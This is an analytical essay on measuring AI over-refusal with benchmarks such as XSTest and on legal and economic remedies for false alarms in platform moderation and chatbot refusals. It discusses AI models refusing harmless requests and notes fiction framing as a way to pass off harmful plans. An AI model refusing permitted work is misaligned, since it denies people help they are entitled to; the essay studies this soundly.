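Some benchmark prompts are very artificial, such as XSTest's discrimination question about why white grapes shouldn't have children. Röttger and colleagues accept that such prompts are contrived, but argue that a refusal still reveals oversensitivity to certain words. They also think some over-refusal is worth tolerating if it makes a model much safer. Refusing to plan a massacre for a television script, for example, may stop people from passing off a real plan as fiction.

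Labels can be wrong or disputed. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their checks are harmful, or around 1,400 of the 80,000, which is more than the hard set contains. Models are more likely to refuse these prompts, and the hard set consists of prompts that models refused, so mislabelled prompts could make up a substantial part of it. A model might then get a worse score for correctly refusing harmful prompts.

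Sometimes no correct label exists. Tasawong and colleagues labelled an item "sensitive" when their four annotators reached no clear majority. People disagreed, for instance, about criticism of Thailand's royal family. The researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe, so blocking one was a false alarm. If they had counted these prompts as harmful, blocking one would have been a correct detection.

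Automated grading adds further errors. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases counted a GPT-4 answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with an apology. By Jordan's count, this method gives GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33% over all the test sets, compared with 21% when two other models judged the answers. For Opus 5 it gives 7% instead of 11.5%, because that model refuses more conversationally.

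Language models grade refusals more reliably than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two language models as graders and found a correlation of 0.99 between the over-refusal rates they measured, but only 0.36 between the rates of harmful answers. Telling a lower threshold from a better classifier requires estimates of both over-refusals and misses, and the estimate of misses is therefore less reliable.

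Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of how often a model refuses ordinary users. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences kept refusals below 1% on average across science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. If one harmless request in 1,000 resembled those in XSTest, a 16-point increase would add only 16 refusals per 100,000 requests, which is compatible with the low rates that laboratories report for live traffic.

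### Does liability make models refuse more?

None of these benchmark studies links refusal rates to liability or records which lawsuits, fines or deadlines the developers faced. Al Hasan and Biswas find that models from the same family behave alike across generations, which suggests that the developer's training choices matter. Those choices could reflect fear of lawsuits, a wish to please business customers, or a careless mix of training examples.

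A better study would give many models the same private set of paired prompts every month. If a lawsuit over self-harm led a company to lower its threshold, its models should start refusing more questions about self-harm, both harmless and harmful. Refusals should change less on unrelated topics, such as burglary, and in models from companies that face little risk of such a suit. If the company's models refused more of the harmful prompts but no more of the harmless ones, a better classifier would be the likelier explanation.

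Companies often change a model's training, system prompt and filters together, so the researchers should test dated versions and record whether the model or a filter refused. A new law that applies in only one place would help, because they could send the same prompts to the same model from accounts inside and outside that place.

Such a study would need a larger benchmark than XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts across all its topics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 7%, researchers would need about 2,200 harmless prompts on the affected topic in each period, or fewer if they reused the same prompts.

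## What would make false alarms cost the firm something?

Lawmakers could charge firms for wrongful removals, pay them to host more posts, or make them fund users' appeals. If such a measure works, the firm raises its threshold, so more harmful content also gets through. In the million-item example, cutting a firm's cost ratio from 100 to 10 reduces false alarms from about 160,000 to 16,000, but the classifier then misses 4,000 more harmful items.

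Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does. If a miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, the change cuts total harm from 174,000 units to 72,000. If it does 100 times as much, the total rises from 316,000 to 574,000. Making false alarms more expensive for the firm helps when it has been treating misses as worse than they are.

### Charging for mistakes or paying for speech

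If a strictly liable platform earns 10 cents from a post worth $1 to society, and each harmful post does $100 of harm, then without human checks the platform removes any post with more than a 0.1% risk of being harmful. The best cut-off for society is 1%.

Suppose a law charges the platform an amount t for each harmless post it removes. Removing a post with risk λ now costs (1 − λ)t on average, while hosting it still brings in p − λh. The platform does equally well either way at

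λ = (p + t) / (h + t),

so a charge of 91 cents moves its cut-off to 1%.

Grimmelmann and Zhang analyse a subsidy instead, which pays the platform for every post it hosts. In this example, a subsidy of 90 cents a post would align the platform's cut-off with society's. They also analyse must-carry rules, which require a platform to host everything, and negligence rules, which make it liable only for posts above a set level of risk. The table applies these ideas to the million items. The last column leaves out charges, subsidies and damages because they only move money between parties.

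| Rule | Harmful posts left up | Harmless posts removed | Platform's profit | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 160 | 556,000 | $28,000 | $418,000 |
| Strict liability and a 91-cent charge per wrongful removal | 1,600 | 157,000 | −$218,000 | $676,000 |
| Strict liability and a 90-cent subsidy per hosted post | 1,600 | 157,000 | $676,000 | $676,000 |
| Strict liability with damages cut to $10 | 1,600 | 157,000 | $68,000 | $676,000 |
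| Negligence, with liability above a 1% risk | 1,600 | 157,000 | $83,000 | $676,000 |
| Must-carry without liability | 10,000 | 0 | $100,000 | $0 |

The charge and the subsidy lead to the same removals, but the charge makes the platform unprofitable. Even a charge of 6 cents per wrongful removal would wipe out its profit. If the platform closed, society would lose the $418,000 of value it had under strict liability alone. Real platforms pay for few of their misses, so they could afford a larger charge. Still, an imperfect classifier makes both kinds of error at any useful threshold, and a small service that pays for both may be better off shutting down.

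The subsidy would cost about $750,000, for posts that earn the platform $83,000. Grimmelmann and Zhang point out that a regulator would have to estimate the posts' benefits and harms and the platform's revenue, and also fund the subsidy. Subsidizing only the posts between the two cut-offs would cost at most $360,000 in this example, but the regulator would need even more information. A platform could also collect a flat subsidy on worthless posts that nobody reads.

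Cutting the damages costs the public nothing, but victims would receive a tenth of what they lost.

A charge also has to allow for mistakes that nobody reports. In spring 2020, owners appealed about 3% of YouTube's removals. If users proved only 3% of wrongful removals, the charge for each proven mistake would have to be about $30 to average 91 cents per wrongful removal. If the money went to the user, some people would post harmless material designed to trigger the classifier.

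### Duties to host

Under the must-carry rule in the table, the harm from the 10,000 harmful posts cancels all the benefit of the other posts. Grimmelmann and Zhang find that must-carry is worthwhile only if the additional posts do more good than harm. Must-carry can also force a platform to close if the platform loses more money hosting the additional posts than it earns from the rest.

A "lawful must-carry" rule lets the platform remove harmful posts but requires it to host all harmless ones. The platform therefore cannot remove a doubtful post without checking it, because the post might be harmless. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that without liability, the platform would check only posts that lose it money, so profitable harmful posts would stay up.

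Adding strict liability to this rule would give the platform a reason to check profitable posts too. If a check costs 20 cents and is always right, the platform in the example would check every post with more than a 0.2% risk. The value to society would rise to $869,000, more than under any rule in the table, but the platform would lose $22,000. A modest subsidy could make sense here, because $22,000 would keep the platform open.

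### Liability that stops at a limit

The negligence rule in the table works well because the regulator has set the limit at exactly the right level. The rule would work like strict liability if the limit were too low and like immunity if it were too high. Even at the right limit, the victims of the 1,600 harmful posts below it receive no compensation.

When human checks are possible, a good negligence rule stops the platform from wasting money checking posts that are almost certainly harmless. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that the platform still removes too many of the riskiest posts unread, because it gains less than society does from finding the harmless ones among them.

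Conditional immunity sets a budget for total harm. A platform owes nothing if it stays within the budget, but if it exceeds it, it owes damages for all the harm, including the part within the budget. In the example, the right budget is about $159,000. Exceeding it by one harmful post would leave the platform owing that whole amount, nearly twice what it earns from a million posts. A platform unsure of the exact budget has good reason to stay far below it by removing more posts.

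A court held that the internet provider Cox's policy on customers who repeatedly infringed copyright was too weak to qualify for legal protection. Cox also faced a $1 billion award, which an appeals court later threw out.

A law can also judge a platform's whole system without such a sudden jump in liability. Van Hoboken and Keller (2019), in *Design Principles for Intermediary Liability Laws*, compare this approach to food safety standards, which tolerate a few insect parts per million because demanding fewer would cost too much. A regulator could set limits for misses and false alarms, and penalize only platforms that exceed either one.

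Those limits have to be achievable together. The million-item classifier can catch 64% of harmful items while flagging 5% of harmless ones. No threshold would let it catch 95% at that false-alarm rate. To reach 95%, the firm would need human reviewers or a classifier whose two bell curves were about 3.3 standard deviations apart instead of two.

### Appeals inside the platform

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to contest a removal. A platform must give what the European Commission calls "clear and specific" reasons for the removal and must handle complaints about it. According to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

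These appeals probably help users more than they change thresholds. If each appeal costs the platform 20 cents in reviewer time and 34% of wrongly affected users appeal, a wrongful removal costs the platform about 7 cents more on average. That would reduce a cost ratio of 1,000 to about 600. If only 3% appeal, the ratio hardly changes. A successful appeal also restores the post, which can then earn the platform money again.

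Users can also appeal decisions that enforce a platform's own rules, but an appeal usually won't restore a lawful post that those rules forbid. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own rules rather than national or EU law.

The act also requires platforms to stop processing notices, for a time and after a warning, from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. It gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organizations that a national authority has approved, in return for careful reporting. Grimmelmann and Zhang consider this a clever answer to the problem that a platform learns little from a complaint if the sender has nothing to lose by sending a false one. American copyright law penalizes people who knowingly send false notices, but courts have interpreted that penalty so narrowly that it rarely deters anyone.

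### Independent dispute bodies

A user can also take a dispute to an independent body without first appealing to the platform, though the smallest platforms are exempt, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, covers six platforms and received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

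The most complete results are in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The table includes only cases where the centre saw the content.

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

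These figures show that reviewers often disagree with platforms in both directions, but they are not error rates for all decisions, because people choose which ones to dispute. The later report found that platforms had broken their own rules by leaving content up in 86% of more than 1,000 scam cases.

In another 7,378 cases, 72% of all its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. These rulings show only that the platform didn't cooperate. Counting them as proven mistakes would raise the share decided against platforms from 59% to 88%.

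Losing a dispute has little consequence for a platform because the decisions aren't binding. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, all about content that platforms had left up. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful in which the platform had carried out the centre's decision.

The decisions also took 65 days on average, which may be soon enough for someone who wants an account back but is far too late for a post about current news. For each decision the centre made in a year, users across the EU appealed about 8,000 decisions to the platforms themselves.

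### Who pays for a dispute?

Eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies were available in the EU by September 2026. All are free for users, and the platform pays even when it wins, as Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. They argue that these fees encourage the bodies to handle more cases rather than decide them well.

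A fee for every dispute is a poor way to charge for false alarms, because a platform pays it even when the disputed removal was correct. It also pays when someone disputes its decision to leave a post up, which makes misses more expensive. In the year to March 2026, 39% of the centre's eligible disputes sought the removal of somebody else's content and 16% sought to restore a user's own. The rest were mostly about suspended accounts. The fees could therefore lead a platform to raise or lower its threshold.

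A platform would have a stronger incentive to avoid false alarms if it paid only when it lost a dispute. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a new service for users in Ireland and the rest of the EU, says that platforms will pay the costs of decisions "found against them". But a body that earned money only when platforms lost would have a reason to rule against them. A lawmaker could avoid this by paying the body a fixed fee for each case and collecting a separate charge from platforms that lose.

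The law could also let users sue over removed posts. Van Hoboken and Keller observe that victims of harmful posts can often take a platform to court, while people whose posts it removed rarely can. In 2019 they knew of successful claims to restore content only in Germany, Poland and Brazil. A right to sue would make the two sides more equal, but few people would go to court over one deleted post.

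The Commission is collecting evidence on how the appeals and dispute bodies work. It opened a public consultation on 4 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### Ofcom makes a low threshold more expensive

Ofcom's new measure on intimate images links the amount of human review to the threshold a firm sets, though it doesn't penalise false alarms. The regulator's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* says that a firm will probably need to review a larger share of its matches if it sets its hash matching to favour recall or uses unverified hashes.

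Suppose a wrongful removal costs the firm 10 cents and having a reviewer check a match costs 20 cents. Reviewing half of all matches adds an average of 10 cents to the cost of each false alarm, so it roughly halves the cost ratio. The reviewers also catch some mistakes before they do much damage.

Under Ofcom's code, the first time an image matches an unverified hash, the firm should have someone review it before treating it as illegal. If the firm changes the settings of its perceptual hash matching, the next match with that hash counts as a first match again. This is useful because a firm that loosened its threshold would have to check again whether each unverified hash still produced sensible matches. The firm should also remove a hash from the database if it finds that the original image wasn't abusive, so that one bad entry doesn't keep producing false alarms.

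The regulator expected these rules to take effect in autumn 2026, subject to Parliament, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*. It is too early to know whether they change thresholds, and outsiders may not find out, because the firm doesn't have to publish its record of how it balanced the two errors. Publishing error rates, as the EU requires, would help users compare platforms, but it would hurt a firm only if customers, advertisers or regulators reacted.

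### Warnings, reduced reach and longer deadlines

A platform can do less damage by choosing a milder measure than removal. Van Hoboken and Keller list warnings, lower rankings and loss of advertising revenue among the alternatives.

Suppose that showing a post to fewer people reduces any harm it does by 70% and its benefit by 10%. With the same values for benefit and harm, the best policy for society is to reduce the reach of posts with a risk between 0.14% and 3% and remove only those above 3%. In the million-item example, wrongful removals fall from 157,000 to 59,000, and the value to society rises from $676,000 to about $776,000. But 427,000 harmless posts lose some of their audience, and the people who posted them may never notice. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about such restrictions in March 2026.

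A liable platform will use these milder measures only if the law reduces its penalty for using them. If the fine for a harmful post is the same with or without a warning, the platform has little reason to add a warning instead of removing the post.

The law can also set shorter deadlines for urgent posts than for doubtful ones. In the earlier surge example, a team that can check 2,000 posts an hour receives 6,000 an hour for five hours, and 18,000 posts reach the one-hour deadline unchecked. If the law instead sets a one-hour deadline for the most dangerous third and 24 hours for the rest, the team can spend the five hours of the surge checking the dangerous third as it arrives, and it needs another ten hours for the other 20,000 posts. Even if new urgent posts interrupt that work at the normal rate, no post misses its deadline. However, harmful posts in the slower group stay up for longer,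 and more people may see them unless the platform reduces their reach while they wait.

### Why honest reviewers need protection

More time helps little if the platform can't rely on its reviewers' decisions. Suppose a post has a 20% risk of being harmful, and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time decides that it is harmless. The remaining risk is about 1.3%. The strictly liable platform removes posts at a risk of 0.1%, so it would still delete the post the reviewer cleared. It would do the same to any cleared post that started with a risk above about 2%.

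A law could solve this by protecting a platform from penalties for honest mistakes if a competent person reviewed the post in time and recorded a reason. The regulator would have to recheck a random sample, because otherwise firms might hire people to approve posts after a two-second glance.

Firms also need some protection when they voluntarily look for harmful material. Van Hoboken and Keller warned in 2019 that European platforms could lose their safe harbour by moderating more actively. The Digital Services Act has since clarified that platforms do not lose it solely for searching for illegal content in good faith. Without such a rule, penalties for false alarms would give platforms another reason to stop searching.

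### What about the victims?

The 4,000 additional misses in the million-item example could include threats, scams and intimate images. The people harmed may never know that a new rule made that harm more likely. Spier and Van Loo dispute the assumption that liability inevitably has harmful chilling effects, so they would want evidence of over-removal before lawmakers weakened liability. Appeals Centre Europe's results support some caution, since it disagreed with platforms more often about posts they had left up than those they had removed.

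One alternative is counter-notice, which lets the person who posted the content reply to a complaint. *Decentralizing Content Moderation* (Chang, Segura and Zhang, 2024) compares it with other procedures in a theoretical model. Counter-notice loses the least value to over-removal, voting by users loses the least to under-removal, and a decision by the platform alone costs the least to run.

In their model, a repeated exchange of notices could eliminate both errors. Each side keeps replying until one gives up, and someone who values a post highly will hold out longer than someone it barely harms. But the exchange takes so much of people's time that users are better off overall if the platform decides immediately.

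The model also depends on people holding out in proportion to what they stand to lose. But a stalker may have plenty of time to argue, while the victim may find each reply painful. Counter-notice therefore seems better suited to copyright disputes between businesses than to disputes over intimate images.

### Which remedies would work for AI refusals?

Users usually have no right to appeal a chatbot's refusal. The EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The Digital Services Act's rules on internal complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, so this designation alone does not let users contest a refusal. Even if they could, an appeal that took 65 days would be useless to most of them.

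An AI company can offer a much faster review, because its second reviewer can be another model. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 100,000 harmless requests, and a stronger classifier would clear 80% of them. If users asked for a second check on a tenth of these refusals, 8,000 requests would be answered, compared with 80,000 if the company checked every refusal automatically. Automatic checks also give no advantage to people who complain persistently, some of whom may be trying to get past the filter. Appeals to a human reviewer would be more valuable when a company bans an account or reports someone to the police, since those actions are rarer and do more damage.

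Milder measures work for chatbots too. A company can pass a request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, or train its model to leave out a dangerous detail or ask what the user is trying to do.

A must-carry rule, which would require the company to answer every lawful question, would work badly because asking how to make a pathogen more infectious may be legal. Subsidies seem less necessary here than for social media, because many users pay for the service and can cancel if it refuses too much. However, the company earns only a small part of the benefit when its model helps someone develop a drug.

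A refusal budget checked by an outside auditor is probably the easiest remedy to adapt. The auditor could measure refusals on private sets of harmless requests, separately for subjects such as biology and computer security, and the company could face a penalty for exceeding the limit. For most subjects, this would give the company a reason to refuse fewer harmless requests without making any single dangerous answer more acceptable. A tight budget could do more harm than good for weapons, where one miss could kill many people, unless the company also had a better classifier or a way to vet the people who need the answers.
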